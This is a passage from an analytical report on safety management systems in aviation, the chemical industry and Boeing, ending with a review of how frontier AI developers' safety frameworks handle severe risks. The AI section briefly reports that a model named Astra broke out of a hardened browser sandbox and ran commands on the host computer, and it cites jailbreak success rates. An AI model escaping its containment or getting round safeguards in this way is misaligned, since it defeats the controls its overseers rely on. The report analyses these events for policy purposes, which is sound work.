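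Pilots, controllers and mechanics report safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and its staff remove the names before sharing the reports. The FAA also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and has a clean record for the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. Because people choose whether to report, the reports can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

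Airlines also had to get junior crew to voice concerns and captains to listen. In December 1978, a United crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The flight engineer mentioned that fuel was low but did not insist, and the aircraft ran out of it and crashed, killing ten people. United began a new kind of training in 1981, and other airlines followed. Captains practise inviting doubts, and junior crew practise stating a concern and repeating it more firmly if the captain ignores it. Researchers have found it easier to show that this training changes behaviour in a simulator than that it prevents crashes, which are too rare for a reliable comparison.

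Most large airlines also search the recorded data from routine flights for times when the aircraft went outside the limits, such as an approach that was too fast or too steep. BP had similar records of start-ups at Texas City, but nobody searched them in this way.

When a fault affects a whole type of aircraft, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a legal order that operators must obey to keep flying it. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) describes a report that led to one. In 2023 an airline told Boeing that oxygen generators, the canisters that supply passengers' masks, had slipped out of position on two of its 737s. The adhesive on a pad under the straps had failed. Boeing changed the pad on new aircraft that December. In June 2024 it told airlines how to inspect and refit existing aircraft, and on 25 July the FAA made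 the work compulsory. Within about two years, the airline's report had led to repairs on other companies' aircraft, which the airline had no power to fix itself.

### The accident rate

MIT News' *Study* gives Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra's long-run figures for the risk of dying on a commercial flight worldwide. The figures include deaths from deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

| Period | Passenger boardings per death | Improvement on previous period |
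|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

More recent accident rates are per flight rather than per boarding. IATA recorded 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal and killed 394 people on board, 241 of them on one Air India flight. Single years vary a lot, so five-year averages are more useful. There was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016.

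Safety management systems cannot explain most of this fall in risk. ICAO, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, required airlines to have them only from 1 January 2009. The risk per boarding had already fallen by 87 per cent between 1968–1977 and 1998–2007, which is about nine-tenths of the total drop up to 2022.

The later figures are more consistent with an effect from safety management systems, because 2008 to 2017 saw the largest proportional improvement of any decade. But the United States did not require its airlines to have these systems until 2018, as the aviation editor Russ Niles notes, and no passenger died in the crash of a US airliner in the nearly nine years before that deadline. Some airlines had adopted the systems voluntarily, so they may still have contributed to that record. Barnett attributes the long decline to several causes, including collision-avoidance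 equipment, extensive training and the work of the FAA and the NTSB.

IATA reports that airlines on its safety audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. Airlines that pass the audit probably also have more money, newer aircraft and stricter national regulators, so the gap does not show the audit's own effect on safety.

### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two planes. On both flights, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

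Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose higher when it was already high. A program called MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal tail. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In its first design, MCAS worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and also needed a signal from an instrument that measured acceleration. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, dropped the acceleration signal and let it move the tail about four times as far. If the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

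In its safety assessment, Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". American guidance accepts a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one up to about once in a billion. A fleet of 400 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could meet the limit for major failures and still have 12 false activations a year. The rating therefore made sense only if pilots could reliably deal with nearly all of them.

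Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and counter it with ordinary controls. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail's movement but not the sensor fault behind it. In a real failure, the faulty sensor also triggered a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, along with alerts about speed and altitude. The pilots' manual did not explain MCAS. A congressional investigation later found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic.

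The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to act on its behalf. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, an expert panel's report from February 2024, describes the arrangement. More than 1,000 people at Boeing approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft for the FAA. They must act independently of Boeing, which pays them. In a 2016 company survey obtained by congressional investigators, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

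As the MAX project went on, the FAA delegated more and more approvals, including the assessment that covered MCAS. The FAA still decided what training pilots needed, but the specialists responsible did not know that MCAS now worked at low speeds. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those specialists, although a jury acquitted the only pilot whom prosecutors charged. The FAA might have missed the danger even if it had delegated nothing, because Boeing controlled the information.

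The other safeguards did not prevent the crashes either. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same failure on the same aircraft, cut the power to the tail's electric motor and landed safely. Their written report mentioned neither the stall warning nor the switches they had used to cut the power, so the mechanics and the next crew lacked the most important facts. After the crash, the FAA directed pilots to follow an existing emergency procedure. It estimated that about 15 more MAX aircraft would crash over the life of the fleet without a proper fix, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, later than most other countries, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

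### What the expert panel found

Boeing was slow to adopt a safety management system. When the FAA asked manufacturers in 2009 about making such systems compulsory, the company answered that it expected little benefit for itself. In 2015 it agreed to implement one as part of a settlement over alleged quality and certification lapses. The FAA accepted the system in December 2020, the same month Congress ordered an outside review of safety management at Boeing.

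The panel, which included specialists from NASA, the FAA and industry, worked from March 2023 to February 2024. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by the company and its unions, and held over 250 interviews of at least an hour each. Interviewees ranged from factory workers to a board member and included FAA staff.

Boeing's documented system matched the international and American frameworks. But the panel thought Boeing had written the documents mainly to show compliance, and many employees could not explain the system's purpose or their part in it. The manuals set out duties for safety specialists and mostly left everyone else to infer theirs. The manuals also kept changing, and when Boeing revised the main one between 2022 and 2023, it described the changes only as a "Major Rewrite". Boeing monitored training by counting how many people had completed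 a course, without measuring what they had learned.

Boeing had several channels for reporting hazards, and employees did not know which to use. They doubted that the main one, Speak Up, was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, but these reports often never entered the system. A manager could also investigate a complaint from their own chain of command while deciding the complainant's pay. Airline crews who report to NASA do not have this problem. Boeing, its machinists' union and the FAA had agreed on a non-punitive reporting scheme in Washington state, but not all of the company's other sites had one.

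The panel found that Boeing had detailed procedures for judging the safety of a product decision but none for identifying which business decisions might affect safety. BP had the same gap in its procedures when it cut budgets at Texas City. Product safety accounted for only about 4 per cent of Boeing executives' annual bonus for 2022.

The panel relied mostly on qualitative methods, so it could not say what share of the workforce was confused. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some of the interviewees, though that seems more likely to have softened the criticism than to have produced it. The NTSB later interviewed 15 factory staff and contractors, and none could say what a safety management system was. If a fifth of the workforce had known, the chance that nobody in a random group of 15 would know was about 1 in 28. These 15 were not a random group, but they worked on the production line where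 the next failure happened.

### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 was climbing out of Portland when a panel about five feet high blew out of its side. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. The cabin lost pressure, but the crew landed safely and nobody suffered more than minor injuries. The four bolts that should have stopped the plug from sliding upwards were missing. Michigan Public (2025) reported that any one of them could have prevented the blowout.

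The fuselage had reached Boeing's factory at Renton, Washington, with faulty rivets beside the plug. On 18 September 2023 someone opened the plug so that contractors could replace the rivets, which meant taking out the plug's bolts. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have listed the work needed to restore the plug and triggered an inspection, but nobody created one. The next evening, when none of the door specialists were working, someone closed the plug without the bolts. A photograph that staff sent each other that evening shows empty bolt holes. Investigators never learned who opened or closed the plug.

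On 20 September a quality inspector signed off the area. Her task was to check that colleagues had signed for each step of the rivet work. This did not involve looking at the aircraft, and the interior panels already hid the plug. Occidental's auditors had examined Piper Alpha's permits in much the same way.

The removal instruction was more than 50 pages long and listed more cases where staff did not need a record than where they did. Boeing had revised it 11 times in ten years and sent staff 12 reminders about it between 2020 and 2023. According to the company's manufacturing executive, each attempt to clarify the instruction had made it more complex.

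Training was also poorly suited to the job. New members of the door team learned by watching colleagues, who rarely had to open a plug. The man who usually did it, who had about 25 years' experience, was on leave. Boeing's files show 62 openings or removals of plugs since 2018, each with a removal record, but a search of the files could not find openings that nobody had documented. The inspections after the accident are more reassuring because they found the bolts in place on every other aircraft that airlines checked.

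Boeing had also lost many experienced workers after the MAX grounding and during the pandemic, then hired quickly in 2022 to raise production. An executive estimated that the share of 737 staff with more than ten years' experience had fallen in a decade from about half to between 25 and 30 per cent. The NTSB found that Boeing had never carried out a management-of-change review of this loss of experience.

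The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight. It called Boeing's safety management system immature and said the system had not identified the risk in advance. That is slightly harsh, since Boeing had used the system in June 2023 to open a risk assessment of parts removals. But there was already a decade of evidence that the instruction for removals did not work, and Boeing was still working on the assessment when the plug blew out seven months later.

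The FAA had much of that evidence too. It had dealt with 16 compliance issues involving the instruction since 2018, but its planning tools did not link them. In the year to September 2023, its inspectors recorded 68 possible violations at Renton but did not cite the instruction in any of them. The agency had accepted Boeing's safety management system because the required processes existed, but had not audited how they worked in the factory. Most of the inspectors interviewed had not yet received any training in such systems.

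The flight also showed the limits of the NTSB's powers. In 2011 it had recommended that the FAA require hands-on training in communicating while using oxygen masks, but the FAA issued advice instead. When the Alaska pilots took off their masks, they could not hear each other or air traffic control, because they had not pressed a reset switch. They had to put the masks back on for the rest of the flight.

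### Repairs and new rules

The day after the blowout, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft until airlines had inspected the plugs. It also stopped Boeing from expanding MAX production and required a plan to improve quality. Boeing cut its list of priority metrics to six, including staff proficiency and hours spent on rework. An aircraft can no longer move to the next position in the factory until staff have completed certain jobs or assessed the risk of leaving them unfinished. New door workers must perform each task under supervision ten times, and only staff with extra training can start a removal.

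The most promising remedy is a change to the plug itself. Boeing designed two extra catches that hold it in place even without the bolts, and workers cannot fit the interior panel until the catches are engaged. The bolts will also hang from cords, so an uninstalled one is easy to see. These changes do not depend on workers reading the instruction. In May 2025 Boeing expected to fit them to new aircraft sometime in 2026, once the FAA had certified them.

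In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations, most of which were addressed to Boeing (*Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024)). The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said in June 2025 that Boeing's new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, had made many safety improvements but that more was needed (OPB (2025)). The NTSB had planned its own survey of Boeing's safety culture but dropped it after a seven-week strike, because the answers would no longer have reflected conditions at the factory in 2023. It instead asked the FAA to commission an independent review, one of 19 new recommendations in the NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*.

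In April 2024, the FAA (2024) extended its requirement for a safety management system to charter airlines and certain aircraft manufacturers, and Boeing has until 2027 to comply. The international standard for manufacturers had applied since November 2013, according to the UKFSC's *Safety Management SARPs* (2009). The American rule gives the FAA the clear authority to inspect Boeing's system that it lacked while the system was voluntary, but inspectors will need to know what to look for.

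The rule also requires a code of ethics stating that safety is the organisation's highest priority (FAA, *Significant Part 5 Changes*, 2024). Boeing's policy said something similar until August 2023, when the company replaced "we make safety our top priority" with "safety is our foundation". The plug left the factory without its bolts a few weeks later, but the old wording is unlikely to have made any difference.

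The Australian Transport Safety Bureau is studying whether airlines have similar problems. Its *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems*, begun in 2025, follows several investigations that found significant faults in how operators had set up and used their systems. The bureau intends to document the most common deficiencies but had published no results by June 2026.

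## Whether safety management systems reduce accidents

In 2012 the Australian Transport Safety Bureau published a review by Thomas of whether safety management systems work. Thomas searched seven databases, found 2,009 articles and kept 37 that measured the effect of a system, or part of one, on safety. Only 14 of the 37 concerned major accidents, and the rest dealt with ordinary workplace injuries.

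Most of the 37 studies were weak. Eighteen relied entirely on questionnaires about how safe people thought their workplace was. Often the same people rated both the system and its results, so a contented manager who rated both highly could make them seem linked when they were not. Only four of the studies on major accidents used objective results, such as leaks or recorded injuries. The only randomised trial, in which workplaces were chosen by chance to receive a programme, did not measure safety outcomes.

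The studies' findings also differed on which parts of a system matter. In a study of the Thai construction industry, the parts that appeared to matter most were incident investigation, audits, control of subcontractors and safety incentives. In a study of American manufacturers, they were hazard identification, tracking of hazard controls and health promotion. Health promotion was also associated with lower accident rates in a study of British offshore operators. A fitness scheme seems unlikely to prevent accidents on a rig, so health promotion may just be something that careful, well-funded employers tend to offer.

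Thomas cautiously concluded that well-implemented safety management systems are associated with better safety. In his summary, he went further and wrote that they appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries. The evidence on major accidents was too limited to support this claim, and Thomas wrote in his discussion that even the latest research could not adequately answer the question.

Robson, Clarke and colleagues (2007) had earlier found much the same in *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions*. According to Thomas, they started with more than 4,000 papers and kept 13, only three of which had a comparison group. The results were mostly favourable, but they would not recommend for or against any particular system.

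*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) is a newer and broader review of 100 studies, covering measures from training to legislation. It found that engineering changes worked best, especially when workers did not have to choose to use them, and that regulation and enforcement had smaller effects. The evidence on audits and certification was too limited to draw a conclusion, although the search for studies went only as far as July 2015.

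### How large a study would have to be

Major accidents are so rare that even a well-designed study would struggle to detect an effect. Suppose that plants without a safety management system have one major accident per 1,000 site-years (one site operating for one year), and that the system halves this rate. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, called the power of the study, and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. For two groups of equal size, with accidents occurring at random, each group then needs about

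(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 + 0.0005) ÷ (0.001 − 0.0005)² ≈ 47,000 site-years.

If the safety management system halved accidents, the researchers would expect about 47 accidents in the group without it and 24 in the group with it. If it cut accidents by a fifth, they would need about 353,000 site-years in each group to detect the reduction.

The next table applies the formula to real American rates from *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007). The study used the accident histories that 15,219 facilities had filed with the EPA.

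| Event | Approximate rate | Site-years per group to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded injury or illness at a plant with 400 workers | 14 a year | 4 |
| Accident causing death, evacuation, environmental harm or $100,000 of damage | 1 in 250 site-years | 12,000 |
| Accident causing death | 1 in 4,500 site-years | 212,000 |

A real study of injuries would need more than four plants in each group because plants differ. But the gap is so wide that nearly all the good evidence concerns injuries.

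If all 15,219 facilities were divided into two equal groups, each group would accumulate 47,000 site-years in about six years. Half of the facilities would have to operate without a safety management system for that long, and governments are unlikely to permit this where the law already requires one. Researchers therefore have to compare accident rates before and after a rule takes effect, or compare companies that chose a voluntary scheme with companies that did not, and either comparison can mislead.

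### Accident records from American chemical plants

The largest before-and-after comparison is *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007), from the EPA and the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. It covered 10,446 plants that filed five-year accident histories in both 1999–2000 and 2004–2005. Reported accidents fell by 21.5 per cent, from 1,477 to 1,160, and most of the fall was in accidents that injured workers. Accidents with effects outside the plant fell only slightly, from 325 to 305. Deaths rose from 32 to 47, an increase equal to the number of people killed at Texas City.

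Kleindorfer and colleagues thought that changed reporting habits could reasonably explain at least some of the fall. Managers have some discretion over whether a minor injury counts, but they would find it hard to leave out an evacuation of the neighbours. However, managers also had wide discretion over reporting property damage inside the plant, and the number of those accidents fell only slightly, which counts against this explanation.

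Before its rule took effect, the EPA forecast that OSHA's standard and its own rule would together reduce accidents by 75 per cent, and it credited a third of that reduction to its own rule. An industry group, Organization Resource Counselors, supported the forecast. The 75 per cent figure is a demanding benchmark because OSHA's standard was already in force when the accident histories began. The overall fall was close to the 25 per cent that the EPA expected from its own rule, but that rule was meant to protect people outside the plant, and the records show no clear gain for them. The plants were also holding larger stocks of dangerous chemicals by the second filing, which could have hidden some improvement.

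Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), from a group of former regulators, reports 335 accidents with off-site effects from 2014 to 2023, or about 34 a year. In the second Wharton period there were 61 a year, from a similar number of plants. If both counts define off-site effects in the same way, these accidents have fallen by nearly half, although the group cites its figure as evidence that the existing rules are inadequate. The rules may have contributed to the fall, but so may newer equipment and the replacement of chlorine at many waterworks, and it isn't possible to tell from the records how much each contributed.

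The same filings help to show whether low injury rates, which had reassured managers at Longford and Texas City, indicate a low risk of major accidents. Elliott and colleagues matched accident histories with OSHA's injury records at 1,086 plants. Those that had a serious accident between 1996 and 2000 had injury rates 24 per cent lower than the others. The link need not be causal, because industries differ in both kinds of risk. Poultry processors, for example, injure many workers but hold few dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants injure few workers but hold many such chemicals.

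After adjusting for the chemicals on site, the researchers found no statistically significant link in either direction. Only 53 of the plants had had an accident of this kind, so the study could have missed a moderate link. There was weak evidence of extra risk at plants with more than ten injuries per 100 workers a year. A very high injury rate may therefore be a warning, but a low one is not evidence that a plant is safe from major accidents.

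### Careful firms and certificates

Companies can ask an outside body to certify their safety management systems. Certified companies often have fewer injuries, but safer companies may also be more likely to apply. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) examined this in Denmark for OHSAS 18001, a widely used standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. The study compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 others.

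Two years before certification, the risk of a severe accident was already 14 per cent lower at the workplaces that were later certified. Three years after certification, it was 15 per cent lower. Almost all of the difference therefore predated certification, which the later figure alone would not show. The researchers acknowledge that some workplaces may have improved while preparing for certification, but to explain the earlier difference, that work would have had to begin more than two years in advance.

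Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, found a better result in American data. Here too, safer firms were more likely to seek the certificate. The researchers then compared how injuries changed at certified and similar uncertified workplaces, which removes the effect of any fixed difference between the two groups. In this comparison, certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20 per cent.

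*Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) applied a similar method to 14,377 certified firms in Alberta. Relative to other firms, certified firms had a 14 per cent reduction in injuries that kept people off work, but only a 3 per cent reduction in disabling injuries. Alberta's count of disabling injuries includes people moved to lighter duties, so some firms may have moved injured workers to such duties instead of preventing the injuries. That explanation does not fit the American study, in which cases involving job transfers or restrictions fell by 24 per cent.

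Other results depend on the industry. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) followed 1,680 firms in Ontario that joined the program around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. It found no clear effect on lost-time injury and illness claims overall. When COVID-19 cases were excluded, claims were 9 to 11 per cent lower than at similar firms, with a larger reduction in manufacturing and none in healthcare. *The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) found no significant difference in injuries or deaths between certified and uncertified workplaces in South Korea.

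Together, these studies make it plausible that a certified system prevents some injuries, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent in favourable settings. Injuries are only weakly linked to major accidents, so the system may not prevent the same share of explosions.

Studying only disasters creates the opposite bias. Where the law requires every hazardous site to have a safety management system, every major accident will happen at a site that is supposed to have one, however many accidents the systems prevent. Perrow's objection that inquiries lack a comparison also applies. If nine in ten plants have overdue maintenance, finding it at nine in ten plants that exploded is no evidence that it makes explosions more likely. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, call accidents the most interesting and least useful objects of study for this reason, and want researchers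 to observe ordinary work instead. Their view seems too dismissive, since an inquiry can trace how a particular barrier failed.

### Safety work and safety clutter

Companies can rarely measure whether they have prevented a major accident, so they tend to measure what they do about safety. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish "safety work", which is activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, from "the safety of work", which is the prevention of harm. They argue that companies use evidence of safety work in place of evidence that people are safer.

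Rae and Provan classify safety work as social, demonstrated, administrative or physical. At a petrol depot, a manager's talk about looking out for one another would be social, and showing an audit certificate to a regulator would be demonstrated. Filling in a risk assessment form would be administrative, and replacing a gauge that sticks would be physical. Only replacing the gauge changes the tank directly. The form may lead someone to replace the gauge, but it may also be filed and have no effect.

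Unlike older theories of ritual paperwork, this one allows that even ineffective safety work may be necessary. A company that could not show regulators, customers and its own staff that it was doing enough about safety would have trouble staying in business, so managers can have good reasons to keep an activity that prevents no accidents.

In a 2018 article, Andrew Rae and others called the accumulation of such activities "safety clutter". It builds up when companies duplicate work, such as by using two forms for the same hazard, and when they apply rules where they do not belong, such as by making office staff follow precautions meant for field crews. It also comes from excessive detail. Boeing's 50-page instruction for removing parts is a likely example. Adding a safety task is easier than removing one, and an accident usually prompts additions. Thomas had raised a related worry, that each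 new component could take time and money from the ones that matter most.

*Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) identified 11 types of clutter on American construction projects, using three focus groups with experienced safety practitioners and visits to 11 active sites. Most were activities that could be useful but were excessive, irrelevant to the job or hard for workers to access. A company could fix these by redesigning them. The rest had little value even when done well.

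The researchers did not measure whether removing clutter made the sites safer, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that clutter directly causes serious injuries or deaths. Relying on workers' opinions to decide what to remove is risky, because a precaution against a rare accident will seem useless on almost every day, as Buncefield's high-level switch did. It would be safer to ask which hazard a task controls and how, and to remove the task only if nobody can give a convincing answer.

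*Differences in occupational health and safety efforts*, a Danish study of certified workplaces, found a group with many systematic procedures but few specific preventive measures, which could be a sign of window dressing. The group was small, so the finding does not show that this is usual among certified workplaces.

### What audits change

An audit normally ends with a list of corrective actions, and companies often report the share they have completed. Adding a missing signature counts as much toward this figure as repairing a relief valve. A company could complete every action on its list without physically changing the plant.

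The Australian researcher Ben Hutchinson, with Sidney Dekker and Rae, studied what the corrective actions from safety audits address. Peter Bateman, writing for the New Zealand magazine *Safeguard*, summarises Hutchinson's research as finding that audits were poor at detecting the weak signals that precede a disaster, and provided comfort more than they uncovered serious problems. Wassenaar (2024), in *Twice as likely to die*, cites the same work to argue that generic audit questions, unrelated to a company's own risks, can lead to corrective actions that miss the actual problem.

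Wassenaar argues more broadly that audits have not had the intended effect in New Zealand, where people are twice as likely to be killed at work as in Australia and seven times as likely as in Britain. The comparison is weak evidence about audits because the countries have different industries and enforcement. Hutchinson's approach is more informative because it examines what auditors asked companies to do. A board could apply it to its own audits by sorting the past year's corrective actions into those that changed equipment, staffing or the way people worked and those that changed only a document. Some document changes are valuable. At Longford, for example, the operating manual needed instructions for the loss of warm oil.

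### The reply that companies implement the systems badly

According to Elliott and colleagues, most practitioners still believe that an effective safety management system is the key to preventing accidents. They attribute the disappointingly small fall in accidents to the rules' failure to get companies to adopt effective systems. The record partly supports this view. The Texas City refinery repeatedly broke its own procedures, and the Navy's SUBSAFE programme suggests that strict documentation can work when auditors also inspect the equipment.

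Thomas adds that some precautions do not need a trial, just as nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes. Logic alone suggests that a company should investigate an accident if it wants to prevent another. The comparison works for relief valves and perhaps for investigations. It is much less convincing for a whole management system, because the effect of going without one is not as obvious as the effect of going without a parachute. Most plants go for decades without a major accident, regardless of the quality of their paperwork.

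Defenders can also use this reply to explain any result. If accidents fall, they can say the system worked, and if accidents don't fall, they can say the company did not have an effective one. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought a research programme was degenerating when its supporters kept adjusting secondary assumptions to explain away failed predictions and made no successful new ones. Rae and colleagues apply his idea to safety science and think much of the field, including research on safety cases, has stagnated in a similar way.

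To test whether bad implementation is the explanation, researchers would have to grade each system before they knew the accident results. If the best-run systems then had no fewer accidents than the worst, bad implementation could not be the explanation. Thomas describes a 1996 attempt in which scores from a standard audit of major-hazard sites in Europe did not predict injuries or leaks. A defender could say that the audit measured the wrong things, but would then need to name a better measure in advance. In the Ontario study, firms that completed at least one of the scheme's action plans had 9 per cent fewer claims, excluding COVID-19, which was no better than participants in general. This counts only slightly against the defenders, because one completed plan is a low standard of implementation.

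Even if the reply is correct, it may not justify a legal requirement. In drug trials, researchers usually count everyone assigned to the treatment, including patients who stop taking it, because doctors cannot make patients finish it. Similarly, a government can require every company to have a system but cannot make them all run it well, so the benefit of the requirement is the average over careful and careless companies.

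Testing barriers would give an answer much sooner than counting accidents, as it would at a single plant. Suppose that alarms and shut-off valves fail 1 test in 10 at ordinary plants, and that defenders of safety management systems predict 1 in 20 at plants with well-run systems. About 430 tests in each group would detect that difference with the usual 80 per cent power, but barriers at the same plant tend to share faults, so somewhat more would be needed. Ten surprise tests at each of 50 or 60 plants per group might be enough. If barriers were no more reliable at the plants with well-run systems, defenders would have to explain how else the systems prevent accidents. Finding more reliable barriers would be less conclusive, because inspectors can test only the barriers they know about, and at Longford nobody had studied the hazard that destroyed the plant.

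## The written safety frameworks of AI developers

A frontier AI developer trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model can write, program or carry out long tasks on a computer. The developer then tests the model, uses it in its own research and usually sells access to it. Each new model may be able to do dangerous things that no earlier model could, so the developer has little accident history to learn from.

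A frontier safety framework is a developer's published account of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The main risks are that a model could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out large cyberattacks, speed up AI research beyond human control, or act against its developer's wishes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other policies cover lesser harms, much as industry separates process safety from personal safety.

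### From 2023 to the current versions

The research group METR proposed written safety frameworks for AI developers in 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

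OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company, which had previously said it would not release a model above "medium" risk, would now consider releasing "high" risk models with suitable safeguards. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the risks the framework covers. That version was still in use when OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. About two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers safeguards during research, internal use and public release. Understanding how OpenAI controls its models therefore requires reading several posts alongside the framework.

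Anthropic's changes went further. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced this commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the second list if its competitors do not. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, explains that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic still promises that, if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay a model that could automate AI research until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

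METR's list, which predates Anthropic's rewrite, includes version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. That version, from September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for misuse and AI research, and adds one for harmful manipulation.

### From a test to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's framework has the clearest sequence of steps, and Astra went through them in August and early September 2026. Staff first measure what the model can do by running automated tests on a version that refuses almost nothing, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since users may later find better techniques. Experts can then investigate further.

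The second step is to compare the results with a threshold. In cybersecurity, a model is "High" if, for example, it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model later broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, making it the first model to reach that level.

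The third step is to apply safeguards. A High model needs them before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text contained no such standard, and OpenAI expected to update the text before any model reached that level.

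OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet tighter security rules and held back its largest training run until 28 August, but it continued smaller-scale training. It announced no new version of the framework in its posts about the model up to the release. OpenAI may have complied with the halt rule if an internal specification is enough, but it did not comply if the standard had to be in the framework. The wording supports either reading, which is a serious weakness in the most important rule in the document.

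The last step is to decide whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of a Safety Advisory Group, which reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision and may accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

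OpenAI's framework has no separate procedure for exceptions, so the person responsible for the business can also grant them. In the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, by contrast, the manager responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive a technical standard. OpenAI's framework does limit one kind of exception. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

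The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, but it sets no numerical limit. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards (jailbreaks), Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has other barriers, including automated filters and restrictions on suspicious accounts, so the real risk should be lower. But without a stated limit, outsiders cannot tell how reliable all the barriers together have to be.

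### Compared with an industrial safety system

The table compares the current Anthropic and OpenAI documents with the main parts of an industrial safety management system. The OpenAI documents include the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which the company published in May to explain how it meets Californian and European rules.

| Part of the system | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
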